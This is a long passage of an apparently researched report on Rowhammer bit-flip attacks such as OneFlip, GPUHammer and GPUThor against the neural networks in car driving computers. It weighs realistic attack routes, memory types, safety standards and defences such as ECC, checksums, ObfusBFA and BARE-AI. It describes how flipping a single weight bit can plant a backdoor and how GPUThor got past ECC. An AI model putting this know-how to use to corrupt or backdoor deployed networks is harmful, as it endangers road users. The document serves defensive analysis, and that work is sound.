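The simulated drives started with the harmful bits already flipped. To flip those bits in a real car, an attacker would have to run a program on the driving computer, find suitable weak cells in its memory and get past any error correction. The car's other safety systems would then have to miss the resulting mistake. None of the experiments described so far involved attempting such an attack on a vehicle.

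### What the press reported and what the researchers tested

Reports on OneFlip, the one-bit backdoor attack, often featured cars. *SecurityWeek* warned in a headline that it "Could Make Vehicles Crash", and Johnivan (2025) gave a similar warning in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*.

The researchers' own publicity encouraged this. A press release from George Mason University (2025), where the team works, opens with an imaginary self-driving car that runs a stop sign and causes an accident. The team's project page, reposted under the title *One tiny flip can open a dangerous back door in AI*, describes a bit flip that makes "a self-driving model" read a stop sign as a speed limit of 90, "causing the car to speed through and hit people".

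The team did not test a self-driving model. Its closest test used the German traffic-sign classifier, whose classes include a stop sign but no 90 km/h limit. The team rated the practical risk as low.

Coverage of GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on a graphics card's memory, was vaguer about cars. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* mentioned "serious implications for autonomous systems", and SecurityBrief Asia listed autonomous vehicles among the uses of graphics processors. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes cloud operators as the users most at risk, and in it the researchers discuss health care, finance and cybersecurity, but not driving. The experiment used general image classifiers on a workstation card.

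### Who could run a program on the driving computer

Hu and colleagues assume that a GDDRHammer attacker can run ordinary programs on a computer's main and graphics processors, without special privileges or physical access. This requirement is fairly easy to meet on a shared server, but a car's driving computer normally runs only software the carmaker has approved, so the attacker would first have to find a way to run a program on it.

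An attacker who could get a forged software update past the car's checks would not need Rowhammer, because the update could replace the network's weights directly. Rowhammer would help only if the attacker had hidden a program in a minor component that lacks permission to change the driving software.

The entertainment system is easier to reach because it has wireless connections and often a browser or apps. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system. However, a Rowhammer attack launched from the entertainment system would work only if it shared memory chips with the driving system.

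In Tesla's Hardware 4, a driving computer that began shipping in 2023, the entertainment processor apparently does not share memory with the two driving chips. *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* (Patel and Kostovic, 2023) reports that all three are on the same circuit board and that each driving chip has 16 gigabytes of memory. The car news site 42HOW counts 40 gigabytes in total, 8 of them on the entertainment side, which also leaves 16 for each driving chip. A program confined to the entertainment processor therefore could not hammer the rows that hold the driving network.

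This separation may become less common. *Multi-Partner Project* (Gutermann, Serdyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry shift towards one powerful central computer per car. NVIDIA promotes its Thor driving computer for personal AI assistants as well as driving models. If both ran on one chip, they would probably share its memory, and their data could end up in neighbouring rows. The attacker would still need to run a program on the computer, since talking to the assistant would not be enough.

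Physical access offers other routes. *Thunderhammer* (2025) describes an attack that flips bits in ordinary computers through a device plugged into a PCIe or Thunderbolt port. It also describes an earlier attack, Nethammer, that used network traffic instead. A 2026 security bulletin from the Abu Dhabi financial centre ADGM lists a flaw that could let someone with physical access run code on NVIDIA's Jetson computers. Jetson computers are related to NVIDIA's driving computers but are mainly for robots and other machines.

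In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that it had gained full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer through flaws that Tesla had since fixed.

Even with a program in place, the attacker would have to search that car's memory for weak cells. This might not take long, since Lin and colleagues needed about a minute to find a suitable cell and use it to take over the machine on the four graphics cards vulnerable to GPUThor. But hammering uses memory bandwidth that the driving software needs, so it might slow that software enough to set off an alarm.

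### What memory driving computers use

According to 42HOW, most carmakers choose LPDDR4 or LPDDR5 memory. It lists LPDDR4 for Tesla's older Hardware 3, but TechInsights' *Tesla FSD HW3.0*, based on an independent teardown, lists DDR4. NVIDIA's two recent driving computers, Orin and Thor, use LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X respectively, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Accelerate Autonomous Vehicle Development with the NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Thor Developer Kit* (2025).

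The table compares these memory types with the Rowhammer results described so far. It shows whether researchers have flipped bits in the same general type of memory, not whether they have done so in the driving computer itself.

| Driving computer | Memory | Flips shown in this type of memory? | Error correction (ECC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Hardware 3 | LPDDR4 or DDR4 | Yes, in both | Unclear |
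| Tesla Hardware 4 | GDDR6 | Yes, on some graphics cards | Unclear |
| NVIDIA DRIVE Orin | LPDDR5 | Not in the tests described here | On by default in production safety software |
| NVIDIA DRIVE Thor | LPDDR5X | Not in the tests described here | Supported |

Tesla's Hardware 4 looks like the closest match to the graphics cards that researchers have attacked, but sharing a memory type with them is only weak evidence that its chips are vulnerable. GPUThor caused no bit flips on an NVIDIA A10, which also uses GDDR6, or on any of the newer Ada-generation cards tested. The vulnerable cards also seem to use Samsung memory, while Patel and Kostovic say that Tesla's comes from Micron. Micron's chips may have different weak cells and a different built-in defence.

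Tesla's design may also limit how often the computer reads the weights from DRAM. Each of the three neural-network cores on a Hardware 4 chip has 32 megabytes of internal static memory (SRAM) for weights and intermediate results. Rowhammer does not affect SRAM. The weights of an 8-bit version of ResNet50 take up about 25 megabytes, so they could fit in a single core's memory. A bit flip in DRAM would then have no effect until the core next loaded the weights. Larger networks would have to fetch weights from DRAM more often.

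The Orin and Thor chips have an Arm processor and a graphics processor that share memory. Lin and colleagues cite an attack on a mobile chip. That attack is evidence that this design can be vulnerable, but it is not evidence that the newer memory in Orin or Thor is vulnerable.

NVIDIA has issued Rowhammer guidance for such chips as well as for its graphics cards, according to a notice from OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers. OSG says the risk depends on the memory device, platform and settings. The only products it lists with demonstrated bit flips are the four workstation cards that GPUThor attacked.

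### Whether error correction is on

NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code*, a manual for its driving computers, states that ECC is on by default in the safety version of its software for production vehicles and off by default in the development version. According to NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)*, a double flip on Thor resets the whole system, and the computer then stops using the affected part of the memory.

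Other chips leave more of the decision to the carmaker. On Texas Instruments' TDA4VE vision processor, ECC protects only the regions of memory that the designer selects. *Deploying DDR Inline ECC on TDA4VE*, by the company's engineers Meng, Bai and Song, recommends protecting the whole memory in safety-critical systems. For designers who want to save space, it gives neural-network parameters as an example of data to protect. Another Texas Instruments guide, *Enabling TI's inline ECC for DDR*, advises leaving image buffers unprotected. That is a reasonable compromise, because the next image soon replaces a damaged one.

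Public descriptions of Tesla's computers do not make clear whether their memory has ECC. Some related hardware lacks it. According to an answer on NVIDIA's forum, *ECC on Jetson Orin Nano*, only the industrial version of the Jetson Orin supports ECC.

Test vehicles may be more exposed than production cars. They may run development software with ECC turned off, and Patel and Kostovic reported in 2023 that Waymo and Cruise used full-sized graphics processors during development and early testing. Gutermann and colleagues consider such processors unsuitable for production cars, partly because they use too much energy. The experiments on graphics cards may therefore apply more to prototypes than to production cars, although a prototype usually has a trained operator and runs fewer unknown programs.

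### Learning the weights from a car

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor or cause a specific error needs the network's exact weights. A carmaker may keep them secret, but every car it sells contains a copy. Cars with the same hardware and software version probably use the same weights, so an attacker could buy one car, extract the weights and use them to plan attacks on others.

How difficult this is depends on how well the carmaker protects the stored files and the running computer. Encrypting the files would not stop someone with full control of the computer, because the weights must be decrypted for the network to run. The Keen Security Lab break-in suggests that such control is possible, at least on older hardware.

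*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) also lists model extraction among the threats to car vision. The attacker usually feeds a network many inputs and trains a copy to give the same outputs. The copy might behave much like the original and could help an attacker design a misleading sign. But its weights would be different, so it could not help the attacker choose which stored bit to flip.

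An attacker who buys a car also cannot use it to find the weak memory cells in someone else's car, because they differ from chip to chip. And a software update could make the stolen weights out of date, much as a little extra training made most of the prepared attacks fail in the OneFlip tests.

### Simpler ways to attack a car

Someone who can already run programs in a car may not need Rowhammer. Miller and Valasek sent commands to the Jeep's controls and could disable its brakes at low speed. Once the Keen researchers controlled the Autopilot computer, they steered the car with a game controller. Both methods are more direct than corrupting the neural network that processes camera images and waiting for it to miss an obstacle.

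But this objection applies mainly to attackers who already have extensive control. Rowhammer is useful to someone whose program has few privileges. If an attack like GPUBreach worked in a car, such a program could take over the driving computer and change the driving commands directly. Rowhammer may therefore be more useful for taking over a driving computer than for changing one particular weight. An attacker might still prefer to change a weight because this leaves the stored files unchanged and could look like an accidental fault.

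Other attackers never need to enter the car's computer. Gupta and Passerone describe many ways to mislead its sensors from outside:

- **Signs.** One team used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a network then read as 80. Another made reflective patches that cause errors at night, when headlights shine on them.
- **Camera timing.** Flickering LEDs can create stripes in a camera's picture that people cannot see but that make a network misread a sign.
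- **Hidden objects.** Printed patterns have made detectors miss pedestrians and cars.
- **Phantom objects.** Electronic displays can show fake pedestrians or vehicles, which may make a car brake suddenly. Printed posters on the road can have a similar effect on some detectors.
- **Lane markings.** Patterns that resemble dirt on the road can steer a lane-keeping system to one side. The Keen researchers achieved something similar on a Tesla with small stickers.

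Attacks that alter what the camera sees require no access to the car's memory, and a single altered sign could affect every vulnerable car that passes. But the attacker has to put something in the right place, where other people may notice and remove it, and the effect depends on distance, angle and light. Rowhammer changes a weight in only one car, but the change remains wherever the car goes, until its computer reloads the network. An attacker who wants to disrupt one junction would probably choose the sign. Rowhammer makes more sense for someone who wants to affect a particular car and already has a program running in it.

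### What stands between a blind camera network and a crash

Most cars have more than one way to avoid an obstacle. How much the others help depends on whether they share sensors, processors or memory with the corrupted network.

| Protection | Shared with the corrupted network | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Radar with its own processor | Little or nothing | May ignore stationary objects |
| Lidar | Often the computer and its memory | An attacker might corrupt its network too |
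| Emergency braking with its own sensor and controller | Little or nothing | Some cars switch it off while driver assistance is active |
| Emergency braking that uses the same network | The network itself | Misses the same obstacle |
| Safety processors on the driving chip | The chip, and possibly the memory | Cannot easily tell that a weight is wrong |
| Second driving computer | Nothing, if it has its own memory and copy of the network | Two computers that disagree cannot tell which is right |
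| Driver | Nothing | Needs time to notice and react |

Radar and lidar provide independent measurements, but the car has to combine them with the camera's output. If the camera network misses a pedestrian that the lidar detects, a system that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle would still stop, but one that requires both to detect it would not. If a single network combines the data from all the sensors, a corrupted weight in its later layers could affect everything it detects.

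Attacks can still fool systems that combine sensors. Gupta and Passerone describe one that fooled several camera-and-lidar systems by adding false lidar data that matched the camera images. Some cars have fewer sensors to combine. In 2023, Patel and Kostovic reported that Tesla used no lidar and had removed radar from its cars, although it was developing a new radar with its own processing chip.

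Safety processors guard against a different kind of error. NVIDIA's Orin has four pairs of processors that work in lockstep, meaning both processors in a pair carry out the same instructions and the chip compares the results. This catches a calculation error in one processor, but if both read the same corrupted weight, they get the same wrong answer. The Thor development computer also has a separate safety microcontroller, according to NVIDIA (2025). Such a chip can watch for crashes or missing outputs, but it probably lacks the computing power to rerun the whole vision network.

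A second driving computer could catch the error if it ran its own copy of the network and the car compared the two outputs. Tesla's Hardware 4 has two driving chips, each apparently with its own memory, so a bit flip in one chip's memory would not affect the other's. This check would not work if the chips divided the driving work between them instead of both running the same network.

Separate emergency braking may offer the best protection against a missed obstacle, as the OpenPilot simulations with false distance estimates suggested, but only if it is switched on. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, but US investigators found that this system was off while Uber's software was driving. The crash involved no attack, but it shows that a carmaker or developer can disable a protection that would be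 essential if the network were corrupted.

### What the safety and security rules require

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. For hardware at the strictest rating, ASIL D, the standard sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years of continuous driving. At least 99% of the relevant single faults should be harmless or covered by a safety mechanism.

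Memory errors are among these faults, which is an important reason driving computers have ECC. The calculations assume that errors happen at random, which would make two in the same small block of memory extremely rare, but an attacker can make them common. GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on a graphics card with ECC on. Most such errors are detectable and need not be dangerous, but they are frequent enough that failure rates for ordinary hardware cannot be used to estimate the risk of an attack.

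Gutermann and colleagues designed an AI chip to help meet the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on the safety of AI in road vehicles. The chip can run slightly different versions of a network on the same input, so the car can disregard answers that vary too much. They designed it for random faults and unfamiliar inputs, not for an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

Deliberate attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Carmakers have to identify what an attacker might target and how they could reach it, then rate the harm and difficulty of each attack and decide whether to remove, reduce or accept the risk. The standard does not prescribe a particular defence against Rowhammer, so a carmaker could follow it and still decide that the attack is too difficult to justify extra protection.

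UN Regulation 155 requires this kind of analysis in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it, but not in the United States. A carmaker must show that it manages cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life before it gets approval to sell a new model. In the EU, the rule has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Its list of threats includes compromised updates, third-party entertainment software and devices plugged into a car's ports, all possible routes for Rowhammer. The regulation does not require a specific test of whether the memory chips resist hammering.

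### The record on the road

There appears to be no confirmed case of a Rowhammer attack on a car in use. Johnivan wrote in August 2025 that OneFlip had "yet to be seen in the wild". The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that none has happened, because restarting the computer and reloading the network could erase the altered weight. George Mason University's release suggests that investigators would probably never find the cause. That may be too pessimistic for cars with ECC, since NVIDIA's systems log memory errors and can record their locations, and a cluster of errors in neighbouring rows would be suspicious.

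The best-known claim that a flipped bit caused a car crash concerns an accident, not an attack. In 2007 a Toyota Camry sped out of control in Oklahoma, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger. At the 2013 trial, the software expert Michael Barr testified for the plaintiffs that a single bit flip could stop an important task in the engine-control software. He said this could leave the throttle open and that the car's safety checks might not catch it.

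Toyota denied that its electronics were to blame. A government investigation with NASA engineers had reported in 2011 that it found no electronic cause for unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, although NASA said it could not rule one out. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the company settled before the jury decided on further damages.

Barr's testimony is disputed expert evidence about what could have happened. Nobody recovered a flipped bit from the crashed car, so the verdict does not establish that one caused the crash. The case involved engine-control software rather than a neural network, and nobody alleged that an attacker had hammered the memory. It is relevant to Rowhammer only for the general point that a single wrong bit can be dangerous when the software has no independent check.

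## Protections and how well they have held up in tests

Protections against Rowhammer can act in the memory, by preventing or repairing bit flips, or in the neural network, by limiting or detecting the damage. Memory protections cover everything a computer stores, including program code, but researchers have defeated the most common ones on at least some hardware. Network protections are often easier to add to an existing computer, but researchers have usually tested them with bit flips simulated in software.

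### Refreshing threatened rows

Target row refresh, the usual defence in memory chips since DDR4, keeps a short list of frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The short list makes the defence cheap to build, but a program that rapidly accesses more rows than the list can hold may keep the rows used in the attack off it.

Lin and colleagues measured this limit on the RTX A6000 graphics card for GPUHammer. The card's memory seemed to track at most 16 rows per bank, and they saw no bit flips until they hammered more rows than that. For GPUThor, Lin and colleagues found that the defence acted only about once every 72 refresh commands, whereas earlier attacks had assumed it acted at every one.

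Refresh management is a newer defence in which the memory controller counts the activations in each bank and, after a set number, gives the chip time for extra refreshes. This helps the chip keep up with heavy use, but the chip still has to pick the right rows to refresh.

Per-row activation counting gives every row its own counter. The weakest cell found on the A6000 flipped after about 12,300 activations. If the chip refreshed a row's neighbours whenever its counter reached 4,000, that cell would regain its charge before it flipped, even with attacks from both sides. Accessing thousands of other rows would not help the attacker, because the chip would still be counting activations for every row.

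The counters take up space, and the chip has to update one every time it activates a row. According to the GPUThor paper, nobody has yet measured the overhead of such defences on graphics cards. A hostile program might also trigger extra refreshes to slow the memory down, which could be a problem for driving software with strict deadlines.

There is little evidence on how well either defence protects a neural network. GPUThor caused no flips on the tested cards with GDDR6X memory, and the team suggests that refresh management in some of those chips may be one reason. None of the attacks on classifiers described so far was run on memory with per-row counting. Both defences need hardware support, so a carmaker could not add them to existing cars through a software update.

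### Keeping programs' data apart

Software can also place data so that an attacker's rows never lie next to the victim's. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) describes two earlier systems that do this. ZebRAM surrounds every row that holds data with guard rows, which absorb any flips. If guard rows alternate with data rows, half the memory is unavailable for ordinary use. Siloz instead gives different users separate regions of the memory chip.

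Both approaches depend on knowing which rows are physically close together. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues triggered flips from rows up to three addresses away, and rows two addresses away worked most reliably. They suspect that the rows' physical order on the chip differs from their address order. A guard row in the wrong place would give little protection.

Memory separation suits a car better than a cloud server because the carmaker knows in advance which programs will run. The carmaker could reserve one region of memory for the driving network and keep apps and other less trusted software out of it. This would not stop an attacker who had already taken over a program inside the reserved region.

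### How error correction works and what it costs

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits to repair bits after they flip. The simplest example stores four copies of each bit, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. The table shows what happens to a stored 0.

| Flips | Memory now holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Corrected to 0, because most copies agree |
| 2 | 0011 | Detected, but a tie cannot be corrected |
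| 3 | 0111 | Wrongly "corrected" to 1 |
| 4 | 1111 | Missed, because this is a valid way to store 1 |

Real memory calculates check bits from a whole block of data, which requires far fewer extra bits. One flip still leaves the block closest to the correct version, but three can leave it closer to a wrong one. Lin and colleagues infer from their tests that the A6000 uses one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data.

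In the GPUHammer tests, turning on ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, reduced the card's data transfer rate by up to 12% and used about 6.5% of its memory. Because ECC would have repaired every flip in that study, NVIDIA advised customers in July 2025 to make sure it was on. The advice covered several generations of workstation and data-centre cards and the embedded Jetson computers, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

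Stronger codes can correct more flips but need more check bits. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, give an approximate formula for the extra memory needed by one common family of codes:

overhead ≈ t × log₂(n) / k

Here t is the number of flips the code can correct in a block, k is the number of data bits in the block and n is the total number of bits, including check bits. For a block of 128 data bits, the logarithm rounds up to 8. Correcting one flip then takes 8 check bits, or 6.25% extra memory, and correcting three takes 24, or 18.75%. Checking each block also takes more time and energy.

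### How GPUThor defeated ECC

GPUThor, which the Toronto team published in August 2026, caused so many bit flips that some landed in the same 16-byte block. On four graphics cards with ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 pairs of flips and two groups of three that shared a block. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the pairs and both groups of three.

The A6000 was the only card on which the team could enable ECC. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct. One further error involved three flips, which ECC processed as a single flip, changing a fourth bit. The program then continued with the wrong data.

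The 94 detected errors occurred about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. If each reset took about 20 minutes, as the team estimates for a cloud server, an attacker could keep the card out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

The team also used such errors to take over the host computer. Programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds after the card detected an error and could still use the corrupted data in that time. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable for the takeover, which worked if the IOMMU was off. The undetected triple flip allowed the takeover even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable cells took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

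Some press reports overstated the findings. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* said that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper shows this only for the A6000. The article also said that NVIDIA's A100 server card might be at risk. The paper argues that ECC on such cards would not stop a triple flip if one occurred, but the team found no flips in the type of memory those cards use.

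The GPUThor team did not use its flips to corrupt a neural network while ECC was on, and doing so directly would be difficult. A pair of flips in the network's weights would normally stop the program, and the 10-millisecond gap is shorter than the 25 milliseconds between pictures at 40 pictures per second. To leave a damaged weight in use, an attacker would need a triple flip in the right place, and the team found only one triple flip of any kind with ECC on. Taking over the computer first and then rewriting the weights seems more practical.

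ECC can also warn of an attack. With ECC off, the A6000 had 57,247 flips but only 53 pairs of flips in the same block, about one per thousand flips. An attacker who searches the memory with ECC on would therefore usually cause many corrected errors before the first uncorrectable one. A computer that monitors the error count could raise an alarm long before then. However, the A6000's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an attacker who already knows the right cells would cause fewer errors.

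NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. The company now recommends combining ECC with IOMMU protection and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, according to OSG. A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. NVIDIA said it had seen no bit flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e memory under the same attack, The Next Web reported. The researchers advise against sharing a card between customers who do not trust each other, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

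### Limits on the values inside a network

If a flip gets past the memory's defences, changes to the network can still limit the damage. The simplest is to record the largest value that each layer produces on ordinary pictures and reduce anything above it to that value. In the earlier example, one flip turned a weight of 0.01 into 655 and raised a sum from about 2 to 330. If the largest value recorded for that layer were 6, the 330 would be reduced to 6. This is still wrong, but later layers can often tolerate an error of that size.

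The method needs only a comparison or two for each value, so it should add little delay. It also runs on every picture rather than on a schedule. But the limits must be loose enough to allow for unusual scenes, so smaller errors can get through.

Rahaman and colleagues compared their own system, BARE-AI, with two published range-limit methods in tests with up to 1,000 random bit flips. BARE-AI detected the damage about 93% of the time, while the range-limit methods detected it 78.5% and 82.3% of the time. The comparison is not independent, since the researchers developed BARE-AI. It also measures detection, and a range limit can reduce damage without raising an alarm.

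Quantisation also keeps weights within a fixed range, although a dozen chosen bit flips can still ruin an 8-bit classifier. Some designs store weights as single bits, so a flip can only switch a weight between two values. Yan and colleagues report accuracy losses of about 4.1% for BIN, which converts some of the weights this way, and 2.9% for RA-BNN, a fully binary design. Rahaman and colleagues say RA-BNN loses no accuracy, so the loss may depend on the network or on what the design is compared with.

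### Checksums and clean copies

A checksum is a short number calculated from a larger set of data. The computer calculates one from the correct weights, stores it safely and repeats the calculation later. If the results differ, the weights have changed.

A plain sum of the weights catches every single bit flip, but an attacker can make two errors cancel. For example, the 8-bit weights 12, −5, 40 and 7 add up to 54. Flipping the top bit of 40 turns it into −88 and changes the total to −74. Flipping the top bits of 12 and −5 instead turns them into −116 and 123, and the total is still 54. A cryptographic hash, a more complex kind of checksum, makes it practically impossible to find changes that leave the result the same.

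Researchers have proposed several checks for neural networks that need less computation or storage. Yan and colleagues describe RADAR as storing only two bits for each group of weights, which cannot reveal every possible change. ACCHashtag stores a hash for each of the most vulnerable layers and leaves the others unchecked. NeuroPots adds deliberately vulnerable "honey neurons" to attract an attacker's search and concentrates its checks there. It made a CIFAR-10 classifier 9.7% slower and reduced accuracy by 1.4%. An attacker who knew which weights a method left unchecked could search them for useful bit flips.

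How often to check depends on how far the car may travel with a damaged network. The distance is the car's speed multiplied by the time between checks. At 100 km/h, a car travels 27.8 metres between checks one second apart.

| Time between checks | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 25 milliseconds (one picture) | 0.35 m | 0.7 m |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |
| 1 second | 14 m | 28 m |
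| 10 seconds | 139 m | 278 m |
| 10 minutes | 8.3 km | 16.7 km |

These are the longest distances the car could travel before the next check begins. If a flip happens at a random moment, the average distance is half as long.

In the simulated attacks on OpenPilot, when STAFI chose which bits to flip and when, the first hazard came after 3.64 seconds on average, but after only 1.3 seconds for faults that steered the car to the right. These times suggest that a check every second would probably come in time for most of these faults, though with little time to spare for the fastest, while a check every ten seconds would usually be too late.

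Checking the weights once a second can add little memory traffic. At 40 pictures per second, a computer that keeps a 100-megabyte network in DRAM reads about 4 gigabytes of weights every second. One full check adds 0.1 gigabytes, or 2.5%. Checking the weights for every picture would double the traffic, unless the computer could check them as it fetched them for normal use.

After a failed check, the computer can reload a clean copy of the network. Reloading 100 megabytes at 1 gigabyte per second would take a tenth of a second. The copy has to come from protected storage, because the operating system may otherwise supply the same damaged data from its own cache. The computer should also load the copy into a different part of the memory, since the attacker could flip the same weak cell again.

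A checksum over the weights does not detect bit flips in the program's code. The checking program and the stored checksum also need protection. Yan and colleagues found only one earlier defence for the code of compiled networks, BitShield, and say it does not work on quantised models.

### Moving the weights out of the attacker's reach

ObfusBFA is designed to make an attacker's preparation useless by changing where the weights sit in memory. Yan and colleagues insert layers that pass their input on unchanged and neurons whose weights are all zero. The network gives the same answers, but most of its weights move by an amount the attacker cannot predict. The system also moves vulnerable instructions in program code by inserting others that do nothing.

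Yan and colleagues tested ObfusBFA against six attacks on weights or code, using CIFAR-10, ImageNet and German traffic signs. The attacker could know the original network and how the defence worked, but not the defence's random choices. Some tests also let the attacker adapt by flipping more bits. They report that the defence greatly reduced the attacks' success. In the tests of attacks on program code, the networks kept their original accuracy.

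The method assumes that random flips are mostly harmless. To test this assumption for code, the team reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in a mathematics library, one at a time. Only 85 of these changes reduced ResNet-50's accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or delays.

ObfusBFA may do little to stop an attacker who only wants to destroy a floating-point network's accuracy. If a weak cell lines up with the top exponent bit of one FP16 or FP32 weight, moving the network by a whole number of weights lines the cell up with the same bit of another weight. GPUHammer exploited this. ObfusBFA should work much better against a backdoor that needs one particular weight.

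Yan and colleagues suggest changing the layout regularly, for example every ten minutes, in case the attacker works out where the weights have been moved. They consider this frequent enough partly because they estimate that Rowhammer takes hours. Elsewhere in the paper they say it can take dozens of seconds, which better fits the attacks on real computers. Ten minutes may still be short enough if finding the new layout is the slow part, but they did not test this with real hammering.

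### Watching the network's activity

BARE-AI, published in October 2026, checks the values that each layer produces for signs of damage. Counters built into the AI chip would measure properties such as the share of values close to zero and how widely the values vary. A small detector compares these measurements with those from the undamaged network. If it finds an attack, the system identifies the layers that have changed most and resets any extreme weights in each one to that layer's average.

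Detection depends strongly on which bit flipped, as Rahaman and colleagues found for FP32 weights.

| Bit flipped | Detection accuracy | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 1–2% | 2–3% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5–7% | 5% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 15–20% | 10–15% |

The weaker results for fraction bits matter less, because those flips rarely do much harm. For 8-bit vision networks, detection accuracy was still above 95%. The team also tested BARE-AI against attackers who knew what it measured and chose flips to disturb those measurements as little as possible. In these tests, detection accuracy was at least 93.8%, and BARE-AI missed fewer than 6% of the attacks.

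False alarms could be a serious problem in a car. If each picture had a 3% chance of triggering one, a car processing 40 pictures per second would have more than one false alarm per second on average. The car would have to wait for several alarms close together before acting, which would delay its response to a real attack.

Repair worked well when a flip made a weight enormous. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 5.2% after 20 flips, and repair brought it back to 72.5%. But after 100 flips of sign bits in a CIFAR-10 classifier, repair raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the attack. This is probably because a sign flip changes a weight of 0.8, for example, to −0.8, which is just as far from an average near zero, so the filter would treat the original and damaged weights almost identically.

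The full set of counters made networks about 10% slower and added less than 3% to energy use and less than 4% to the chip's area. With only 20 counters, the slowdown fell to 6.3% and detection accuracy was 93.6%. But nobody has yet built the complete system. Rahaman and colleagues measured detection with software on a graphics card and estimated the slowdown, energy use and chip area from a circuit design. The software combined three large classifiers, while the circuit design used a much smaller neural network, so the detection rates and the overhead estimates are for different detectors.

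### An enormous weight and a doubled one

Two attacks matter most for comparing these protections. One flips the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight, which makes the weight enormous and ruins the network. The other, the OneFlip backdoor, may only double a weight. The entries for the doubled weight are partly inferences, because most of these protections have no published test against OneFlip.

| Protection | Enormous weight | Doubled weight | Reported cost | Tested against an attacker who adapts? |
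|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Corrects a single flip | Corrects a single flip | 3–10% slower, about 6.5% of memory (A6000) | Yes, and defeated on the A6000 |
| Range limits | Likely to contain it | Likely to miss it | Probably small | Not in the tests described here |
| Hash of all weights | Detects it at the next check | Detects it at the next check | Depends on how often it runs | Not in the tests described here |
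| 8-bit weights | Prevents it | Can still allow a backdoor | Usually small loss of accuracy | Yes, chosen flips still work |
| ObfusBFA | Probably weak in floating-point networks | Probably strong | Small delay, according to its developers | Yes, in software |
| BARE-AI | Detects most cases | Uncertain | 6–10% slower, under 3% more energy | Yes, in software |

Range limits are likely to miss the doubled weight because it hardly changes the scores for ordinary pictures. When the trigger is present, a limit would stop the raised score only if ordinary pictures never produced scores that high. A limit on the feature that the trigger activates might work better, but an attacker who knew the limit could design a weaker trigger.

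BARE-AI's results for exponent bits do not show how it would handle OneFlip. The paper groups all eight exponent bits together, but changing the lowest bit of a 0.75 weight only doubles it, while changing the highest makes it enormous. OneFlip also changes only the last layer, so the earlier layers produce the same values as before.

Any flipped bit changes the hash, even one that would cause harm only when the trigger appears.

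### What a car can afford

A driving computer has limited power and, at 40 pictures per second, only 25 milliseconds to process each picture. If the network normally takes 20 milliseconds, a protection that slows it by 10% adds 2 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels less than 6 centimetres. If adding ECC slowed the network by a further 10%, the total would be 24.2 milliseconds, still just within the limit. A network that already takes 24 milliseconds would exceed the limit even with the smaller version of BARE-AI, which adds 6.3%.

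The most suitable protection for existing hardware is probably ECC combined with a hash of all the weights about once a second. ECC repairs most flips immediately, and the hash catches altered weights that ECC misses. The safety processors in some driving chips may be fast enough to calculate the hash. Range limits are a low-overhead addition that can reduce the damage an enormous weight does before the next check.

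ObfusBFA needs no new hardware, but repeatedly changing a car's software would complicate testing. Carmakers test a particular version of the driving software, including how long each calculation takes, so they would have to show that every random layout met the same deadlines. Choosing a new layout each time the car starts would be easier than changing it every ten minutes on the road.

Whichever method detects the damage, the car needs a safe way to drive while it reloads the network. At 100 km/h, it travels about 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second without the camera network, and a full restart of the computer could take much longer. An attacker could also keep the network out of service by repeatedly causing detectable errors. A second computer with its own memory could take over during the reload, or the car could use sensors that do not depend on the damaged network to slow down and stop.
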